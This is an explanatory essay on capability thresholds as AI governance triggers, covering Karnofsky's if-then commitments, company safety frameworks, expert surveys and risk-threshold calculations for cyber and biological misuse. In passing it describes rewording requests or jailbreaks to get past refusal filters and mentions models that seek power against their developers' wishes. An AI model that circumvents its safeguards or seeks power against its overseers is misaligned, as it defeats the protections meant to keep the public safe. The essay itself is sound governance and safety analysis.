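# Conditions a capability threshold must satisfy to work as an AI governance trigger

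## What a capability trigger is and what it needs in order to work

A capability trigger is a rule for governing artificial intelligence that requires a set response once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. The response may be added protections, tighter limits on who can use the model, or a halt to its training or release. Companies began to publish rules of this kind in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, compares company policies.

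The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model on a very large body of text and other data, rather than programming in each skill, and then tests it to find out which skills it has picked up. Nobody therefore knows for certain whether next year's model will be dangerous, but a developer can decide now what it will do if the model is. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, and worked through one example in detail.

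### A model that can guide a novice to a weapon

In the example, a person without expert training wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. They can already consult textbooks and search engines, but have no expert adviser to answer questions and spot mistakes. Karnofsky considers the hypothesis that a capable enough model could fill that role, and so greatly increase the number of people able to produce and use such a weapon. This is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model's ability could lead to a particular harm.

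The threshold follows from the threat model. An AI model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. "Capability" here means what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so, even if it doesn't by default. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents still has the capability if rewording the request gets it to answer.

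The response in this case is a set of safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Karnofsky first asks that the developer release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. In practice, that means training the model to refuse, running filters that detect and report dangerous requests, or trying to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. He also asks that the developer guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. Karnofsky says a developer that cannot do these things should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

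To know whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In the ideal evaluation, which is impossible to run, the developer would recruit reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only ordinary sources, and tell everyone to build the weapon. The gap between the two groups would be the model's uplift, or how much better people do at the task with the model than without it.

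Karnofsky lists cheaper substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the model's role over chat, so that researchers learn where novices get stuck and can write quick tests from the transcripts. When he wrote, the most common method, and by far the cheapest, was asking the model chemistry and biology questions.

Such questions are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is therefore unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model would make one. Once a model passes all the easy tests, its developer can no longer use them to rule out the danger and may make a precautionary declaration, which means treating the threshold as reached without having shown that it is. A developer that publishes its thresholds together with the responses tied to them has a safety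 framework. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers specifying thresholds, evaluations and mitigations before they develop the models concerned.

### Four conditions

Someone has to name a hazard before any model poses it, in terms specific enough to test for. Otherwise a model can do a kind of harm that no threshold mentions, so nobody tests for it and no response follows. Companies list different hazards. METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some policies covered models that copy themselves across servers and earn the money to keep running, or models that persuade people on a large scale. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation but OpenAI's three categories do not include it, so a model whose only danger was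 manipulation could trigger a response at one company and not the other.

A listed hazard still needs a reliable test. A test can miss a dangerous model, so that no response follows, or raise a false alarm that sets off a response to a model that is not dangerous. Karnofsky gives a typical cause of each error. A model that looks harmless in testing may show the dangerous ability after a different prompt, further training or access to more tools, so evaluators put work into elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A false alarm can occur when a model passes a test of the dangerous ability because it has memorised answers to similar tasks in its training data, so test designers try to keep their questions and solutions off the public web. Most of the harm from a miss falls on the public, while a false alarm loses the developer money and deprives its customers of a useful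 product.

A trigger must also give warning before the dangerous model exists, because good safeguards take a long time to build. Otherwise, the developer must protect itself and everyone else with whatever it has available. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security and other safety teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next tier of models. The interval between a usable warning and the moment the dangerous capability exists is called the lead time. Developers can try to create it with an alert level, a lower threshold that sets off the response while the dangerous one is still some way off. How much lead time this provides depends on how quickly models improve. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time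 a skilled human would need.

Even a correct and early alarm will go unanswered unless the response is feasible, both technically and for the people who must order it. In the weapon example, the filters have to withstand jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get around a model's restrictions. In 2024 Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. If the filters do not work when the model reaches the threshold, the developer can only hold the model back. A company that does so alone puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that carry on.

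### One real threshold: OpenAI's "High" cyber level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Each category has a High level and a more severe Critical level. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by independently carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

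OpenAI defines the hazard in a threat model for each category, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves each one. A danger outside the three categories has no High level.

OpenAI needs measurements to decide whether a particular model can do what the definition describes. Testers cannot attack a real company, so they use cyber ranges, which are mock networks built for testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies on a range in which a model must complete 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network. The paper treats this range as the best public proxy for the abilities that cyber thresholds describe, but not as a direct estimate of success in real crime. It also notes that companies often use private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

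Anterola and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's corresponding level depends on how much additional harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. This brings Google DeepMind's level closer to a risk threshold, which is a limit stated as a probability and size of harm. One model could therefore be High at OpenAI without reaching the threshold at Google DeepMind, although they think the two levels describe roughly the same danger.

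The third condition comes from when protections are due. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development and further safeguards before release. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI therefore needs to recognise a High model before it reaches customers, and a Critical one before training ends. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical cyber threshold, and that it had temporarily slowed down to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment.

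The High level requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. The condition is met only if such safeguards exist when a High model is ready for release, or if the company is willing to hold the model back until they do.

### Where such triggers stand

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, when METR last compared the frameworks, twelve companies had published one. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

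| Developer | What its framework does | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pairs each threshold with a set of required safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sets High and Critical levels in three categories | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Yes | Yes |
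| Magic | Gives illustrative levels for four threat models and promises detailed tests before it releases frontier coding models | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Asks whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Watches for biological and cyber abilities that call for stronger protection | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Rates each tracked ability low, medium, high or critical | Yes | Yes |
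| Amazon | Applies safeguards once evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold | Yes | No |
| xAI | Relies heavily on numerical benchmarks for malicious use and loss of control | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Grades risk by a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy | No | Yes |
| Naver | Covers loss of control and misuse | No | No |
| Cohere | Concentrates on malicious use and harmful outputs, such as malware and illegal discrimination | No | No |

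Seven frameworks have both elements. METR also recorded which policies commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests and which specify when those tests must take place. The four elements correspond loosely to the four conditions. Six frameworks contain all four elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count shows only that a policy has a passage on each element, not how strict the passage is or whether the company has followed it.

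Companies also revise the documents in this count. Anthropic replaced the version that METR read with a third version in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues report that the new text has no cyber threshold, whereas the old one described a possible threshold but put off defining it. In July 2026, they were still using OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version. OpenAI has also written a second document for European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models according to legal limits on computing power, unlike its Preparedness Framework.

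Legislators and regulators have also begun to ask for triggers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The extract METR prints from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to meeting three of the four conditions. It requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

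On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for industry-wide limits tied to thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

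## The case for fixing capability thresholds in advance

METR, then called ARC Evals, first proposed such triggers in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The group asked each developer to state how capable a model it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would stop building more capable models until those protections improved. METR credited much of the thinking to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

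### Why decide before the danger exists

Strong safeguards take staff and time, and they can delay a product or make it less useful. A developer that adopts them too early guards against a danger that may never appear. Under a conditional rule, a developer takes on most of this burden only if a model approaches the threshold. Transformer, an AI news site, argued that until then companies need only write a plan and test their models regularly. This slightly understates the burden, since a company that takes its plan seriously has to start building the safeguards before it needs them.

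People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive can also agree on a conditional rule. METR addressed both people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can support the weapon trigger because it should bring safeguards soon. Someone who expects them in decades, or never, can support it because, as Karnofsky put it in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, it should require little beyond running evaluations.

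METR said this bargain depends on the evaluations being accurate enough. The worried side gets no safeguards if the evaluations miss a dangerous model, and the unworried side has to accept safeguards it didn't need if they keep raising false alarms. METR did not claim to have evaluations this accurate in 2023, and warned that nobody could be sure of building them.

A threshold helps a developer plan. A company that expects to reach the weapon threshold in a certain number of years can work out how many security staff and what defences against jailbreaks it needs by then. In METR's version of the example, protection against theft is due before the developer builds the model, and controls on misuse are due before anyone uses it, including the developer's own employees. Karnofsky hopes that companies would then compete on safeguards, because a company without them could not release its best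 models. Transformer warned that if lawmakers wait for a model to cross a threshold and then take 24 months to legislate, the law may come too late. It still thought it premature to write particular thresholds into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them.

Supporters also expect a published rule to be harder to drop under pressure than a private intention. METR wanted outsiders to be able to check that a developer was keeping to its policy, and wanted no rushed or secretive changes to the text. It also allowed for an exception. If rivals were rushing ahead and every other way of preventing the risk had failed, a developer might continue, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities, who might object, that its work was no longer safe.

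Christiano made a similar case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), arguing that even early policies create urgency about protections and make a pause more likely if the protections are not ready. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, and neither did METR or Karnofsky. The research institute GovAI reported in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic had since loosened its own policy, partly because it feared falling behind if it slowed down alone.

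Karnofsky's primer quotes the commitments the first three developers made when they adopted the idea. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them. It planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better methods. It aimed to trigger the response about sixfold below the level of concern, so that a model could not cross the whole margin between two tests. In December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models that rated medium or lower with their safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that rated high or lower. Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development or add further precautions. The first version of its policy did not specify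 which safeguards went with which threshold.

### What makes a good threshold

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that these companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He proposed five criteria for choosing a threshold, which he calls a tripwire:

- The capability fits a plausible threat model. If developers released such a model widely without safeguards, society would face a risk that it does not face already.
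- Reducing the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards. Where a quick and cheap fix exists, developers can apply it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, and they don't need a trigger.
- Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
- The description can guide the design of a test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

In principle, Karnofsky says, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Nobody can calculate this reliably for models that don't exist yet, so he looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He doesn't quantify either likelihood. If they were one in a hundred and one in ten, each would mean an expected loss of at least $1 billion. Like risk thresholds,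 this criterion takes expected harm into account, but the threshold it is used to choose still describes what a model can do.

The damage also has to remain high after people react to the threat. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a danger that might fail this test. Early cases of AI-assisted fraud could lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, before losses grew very large.

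Karnofsky objects to phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's 2023 framework, because two testers could read them differently. His primer gives example figures for the weapon threshold. The malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the model gives them a better than 10% chance of success. A tester with these figures knows whom to recruit and roughly how many successes would matter.

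To judge what might come soon, he mostly considered abilities that some people already have. He imagined many copies of a model with those abilities, each working through a computer as a remote employee would. This left him with six candidates.

| Capability | What the model could do | Possible damage | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise a non-expert as well as a human expert could, with a substantial chance of a catastrophic weapon | Trillions of dollars, by comparison with COVID-19 | Novices attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute |
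| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023 | Possibly more than a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require top experts |
| General cyber operations | Raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the best intelligence services in remote operations | Hard to estimate | Cyber specialists use the model to attempt difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to take part |
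| Finding software vulnerabilities | Greatly speed up the discovery of new and valuable flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers measure whether their discovery rate rises |
| Persuasion | Greatly increase the number of people persuaded per dollar | Hard to quantify | Persuasion experts try to beat the cost of the best existing methods in a randomised trial |
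| AI research | Do the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speed up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Speculative, but some people fear extinction | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster overall progress |

Only three of the six thresholds have even a rough dollar figure, and Karnofsky thinks the case for the two cyber thresholds is probably weaker than the case for some of the others. He is also unsure what response persuasion calls for. A ban on political persuasion might mostly help people willing to break the ban or steal the model, so allowing it widely may be better.

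### Limit evals

The tests in the last column are what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest tests of an ability that evaluators could in principle run and use within a year or so. The test on advanced weapons has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the United States asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to assess how easily such weapons might spread.

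A limit eval also helps people design cheaper tests. Like the easy chemistry and biology questions, any task a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval can help rule out the danger if the model fails it. For instance, a model that can't spot the mistake in a photograph of a novice's lab work is unlikely to be able to guide the novice through the whole job.

A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled trial doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But evaluators then have no harder practical test to run. Karnofsky says developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and bring in the costly safeguards. Such a declaration is still precautionary, but it comes later than one based on easy quizzes, so it should cause fewer false alarms. However, limit evals are slow and expensive.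 Karnofsky wants them as a backstop in case AI improves rapidly, but that is also when a stronger model is most likely to appear before a long laboratory trial ends.

### What Karnofsky concedes and what he leaves out

Karnofsky describes setting thresholds as making "educated guesses", which developers refine as they learn. He drew up his list from conversations with company staff, government AI safety institutes and subject experts, and made rough damage estimates with collaborators. When he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth threat model for any of the six items on the list, and he accepts that further analysis may rule some of them out. He also expects that threat modelling will never be as rigorous or conclusive as it ideally would be, so companies and policymakers will have to rely heavily on judgement about how likely a harm is and how much risk to accept.

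Karnofsky argues that companies are not waiting for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before they build stronger models, so they should not wait for one before they commit to safeguards. Whether he is right depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. He thinks some safeguards would be worthwhile even if the guess were wrong, because strong protection of a model's weights helps against many threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet. This argument works for security but less well for specialised measures, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, does nothing to stop a cyberattack. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

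Of the four conditions a trigger must meet, his criteria deal most fully with naming the hazard, since the threat model and the damage estimate both help decide what belongs on the list. Requiring testable wording makes measurement easier but doesn't ensure accurate results. The only criterion that concerns timing is that the ability might emerge soon. This helps developers decide which hazards to prepare for first, but a test for such an ability could still give its warning too late.

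Karnofsky's criteria favour thresholds whose safeguards are difficult to build, but they don't require that anyone could have those safeguards ready in time. The AI research threshold is the clearest case. He would ideally want security that could withstand a strong state espionage programme, and a plan for detecting models that seek power against their developers' wishes, but he says it isn't clear how or when reliable detection will become possible. If these safeguards are missing when a model reaches the threshold, the trigger can work only by making the developer stop, and his paper leaves aside how anyone would enforce that.

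### What other experts think

Karnofsky was one of 166 people who answered a survey by researchers from the University of Oxford, GovAI and the OECD (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The researchers invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, most of them from the OECD's AI network, and 116 completed the survey. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the respondents, and about three in five lived in the United States, Britain or France.

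Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey defined a capability threshold as a level of ability together with adequate safeguards, which is close to a trigger. On average, respondents agreed that such thresholds should exist (1.13) and that they should indicate when a model needs extra safeguards (1.21). Agreement was much weaker on using them to decide whether to pause development (0.50), and responses to this statement were the second most divided in the survey. Support for a pause rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not provide adequate safeguards.

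These averages show what kind of thresholds the respondents wanted, but they are weak evidence that thresholds are a good idea. The survey had no direct question about this, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its wording may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. Some respondents questioned in their comments whether thresholds suit advanced AI at all.

Respondents also agreed with several of the objections. They thought the limitations of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21, the same score they gave the thresholds' main purpose). They agreed that many risks lack an accepted threat model (1.06) and that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which abilities (1.13). They were even more worried about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54), and they most firmly rejected the idea that AI companies should set thresholds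 alone (−1.43).

Business respondents agreed less than other respondents that evaluations are too limited, with an average score of 0.67 compared with 1.46. They were also less supportive of requiring a company to tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33).

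## The case for deriving thresholds from expected harm

Karnofsky used damage estimates to decide which abilities needed a threshold, but his thresholds describe only what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for first deciding how much risk of harm is acceptable and then deriving the dangerous level of ability from that.

A limit of this kind is called a risk threshold. One for cybercrime might require that a model add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals use AI to cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers one in 10,000 the highest yearly risk of death that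 a plant may impose on a member of the public, and treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what skills and money they have, and how well society can defend itself. In 2024 they observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They thought this could make capability thresholds too strict.

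Risk thresholds also let a company compare hazards, because it can state all the thresholds in deaths or dollars. A threshold for cyberattacks and one for persuasion may unintentionally allow very different amounts of harm, and a common unit would reveal the difference. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate a risk and then decide that it is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Past incidents provide little data. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments hold the intelligence about likely attackers. Companies also have a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would stop a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor produces the overall figure.

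They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much harm to accept. It then builds risk models, which are threat models that also estimate how likely each route to harm is. It uses these models to work out the capability level at which expected harm would exceed that limit. Testers then only have to measure capability, which is easier than measuring risk.

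Even so, they want the estimates to "inform, but not determine" where the thresholds go. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimate suggests is too lenient if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to doubt the estimate. They would also let risk estimates directly influence release decisions, for example by requiring a company that exceeds a limit to notify its board or run more thorough tests. This caution makes sense while the estimates are poor, but it leaves companies some room for the convenient reasoning that a fixed limit was meant to prevent.

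### One pathway, worked through

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks and biological weapons in July 2026. For cyberattacks, they calculate the harm from each pathway, or type of attack, as the number of attempts a year (N) times the chance of success (P) times the harm per success (h). They do this with and without AI, subtract, and scale the result by an exposure figure (s) that depends on how the developer releases the model:

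Added harm = sum over pathways of s × [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

The exposure figure is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It is 2 for a model whose weights anyone can download.

One pathway is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals break into a network, lock the files and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, so the baseline harm is $100 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited extent in April 2026, adds a tenth as many attempts, and that 60% of these succeed:

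5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes from the 32-step cyber range, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten tries. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other figures themselves. They adjusted the ten baseline pathways to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

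The table below changes one input at a time. The last two rows are hypothetical, and the other alternative inputs come from the paper.

| Input changed | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $12 billion |
| Success rate of 0.30, from an earlier test of the same model | $6 billion |
| Success rate of 0.20, from the range result of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $4 billion |
| Success rate of 0.084, from estimates for each stage of an attack | $1.7 billion |
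| Total cost of cybercrime of $100 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total cost of cybercrime of $1 trillion | $24 billion |
| Downloadable weights | $24 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | $0.1 billion |
| AI doubles the number of attempts | $120 billion |
| Existing attackers also use the model and succeed 60% of the time | $32 billion |

The 0.084 rate is a second estimate of the same quantity as the 0.60. It is calculated by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, such as gaining entry and moving through the network, using figures from an earlier study of ransomware against smaller firms. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the roughly sevenfold difference between the estimates, and they use 0.60 in their total.

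Across all ten pathways, public access to such a model adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic incident. They treat the comparison as a rough guide because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. With the lowest estimate of cybercrime costs, public access still adds $13.6 billion. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. Dropping every pathway open to low-skilled criminals, where defensive AI is likely to help most, would leave about $18 billion.

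The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm holds under large changes to most of the inputs, but it doesn't give a capability threshold. The calculation still gives about $50 billion for a model that never completes the cyber range, because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other crimes that don't need the ability the range measures. That figure doesn't estimate the harm from a weaker model, because Anterola and colleagues keep the help with those simpler crimes at the level they assumed for Mythos Preview. To find the ability at which harm passes $1 billion, they would need to know how that help grows as models improve.

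The lowest level of the cyber threshold they propose is based instead on whether a model completes the full range attack within a fixed computing budget, which no model had done before 2026. They write that this level would stand even if someone revised the dollar figures. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering it, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they name, a single success is enough to meet that requirement.

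The calculation is more useful for choosing a response. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The estimate for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, but it depends on unsourced exposure figures. Anterola and colleagues therefore present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and treat only internal use as clearly below the limit.

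### Biology and AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties and divide an attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the stages after planning have a combined one-in-a-million chance of success. A model that raises the chance of a good plan from 50% to 100% then doubles the overall chance, but only from one in two million to one in a million.

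This is reassuring only while the laboratory and delivery stages stay difficult. The paper cites work suggesting that automated laboratories and biological design tools are already making some of these stages easier. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage, such as making a pathogen from synthetic DNA or taking it from a culture collection, and an estimate that includes only one will be too low.

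They did not set a threshold for biology. Breach reports and cyber-range results provide a check on cyber estimates, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to allow a similar check. They also found no test that covers every step of an attack, leaves room for models to improve and has outside validation. Models already score near the maximum on planning questions, and no test on their list measures delivery.

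A future threshold could rely on expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. It would apply if simulations based on those estimates showed the chance of a successful attack rising by a preset factor, such as two. Most of the gain would have to come from the difficult physical stages. Nobody has yet published estimates of this kind.

They did not attempt an expected-harm calculation for automated AI research, because such research has no precedent and could make many other dangers worse. Instead, they looked for a threshold implied by the leading companies' own wording. They propose that a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

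Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a trend of about 16 points a year. They gained another 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the trend. To reach the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of about 30 points in those 134 days, or about five times the trend.

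The scores come from published test results, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. But the threshold detects an acceleration only after it has happened, and cannot show whether AI or extra computing power caused it. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress may justify more protection whatever its cause. However, they took the factor of five from company policy and gave no estimate of harm to explain why five times the trend would be intolerable and three times would not.

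None of the three results is a threshold derived from expected harm. The cyber threshold depends on a new test result, the AI research threshold depends on company wording, and biology has no threshold yet.

### Compared with what, and in whose hands

Anyone who calculates added harm has to choose a baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) objects that most companies compare a new model with AI that is already available rather than with what people could do without AI. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is an exception, because it uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

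The choice of baseline can decide whether a release exceeds the limit. Suppose a rival already sells an equally capable model to the public. In the worked example, releasing a second one adds $12 billion of ransomware damage compared with a world without AI, but it may add almost nothing compared with the world as it is, because criminals can already use the rival's. A series of companies could each find that their own model adds little while the total harm keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. They don't choose a baseline, but say that whoever sets the limit must define one clearly.

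Jackson and colleagues also complain that companies often leave the scope of a threshold unclear. A threshold may refer to the model alone or to the model as used by a particular kind of person, and an expert attacker can get more out of a model than a novice can. A company that doesn't specify which it means may test with the wrong people and underestimate the danger. Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe.

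Their remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a probability for each of its possible states. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of those linked to it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The variables include how convincing a model's messages are, how well it tailors them to the victim, and how many messages criminals send.

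In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from an automated AI system, the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. A result like this could update the variable for tailoring, and therefore the estimated chance that phishing has become intolerable.

The network can show which variables matter most and can combine test results with expert opinion. But it needs numerical inputs, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that security firms may exaggerate threats to sell their products. They also say no objective data exists for checking whether such a network is right about intolerable risk. They offer the network as a method and don't propose a definitive threshold.

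### Do companies state how much risk they accept?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria for risk analysis and evaluation cover whether a company states the most risk it will accept, ties its thresholds and safeguards to that limit, and commits to halting if the safeguards fall short.

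| Developer | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 33% |
| Meta | 27% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 21% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 21% | 16% |
| G42 | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% |
| Magic | 14% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 16% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 8% |

The best scores for setting a limit were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI, and almost every other company scored below 10%. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI uses a level of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company combines the size of the harm with a probability it would accept, so none has a risk threshold in Koessler's sense.

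Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on whether they give reasons to believe that their thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within their limits. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for linking its security levels to threat models. Six of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their safeguards were adequate, which is the baseline problem again.

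These grades cover what companies have published, and a company may do more or less in practice. Scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's grade is for the policy it replaced in February 2026. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose their criteria as goals and expected a young industry to fall short. The lack of a stated probability doesn't depend on the scoring, though, because anyone can check the texts for one.

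### Does the calculation remove the guesswork?

The ransomware example still relies on guesses, but readers can now see them. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale", and two people could disagree about whether a model has reached it without finding out why. With the worked example, they can see, for example, that one expects 60% of the extra attacks to succeed and the other expects 8%.

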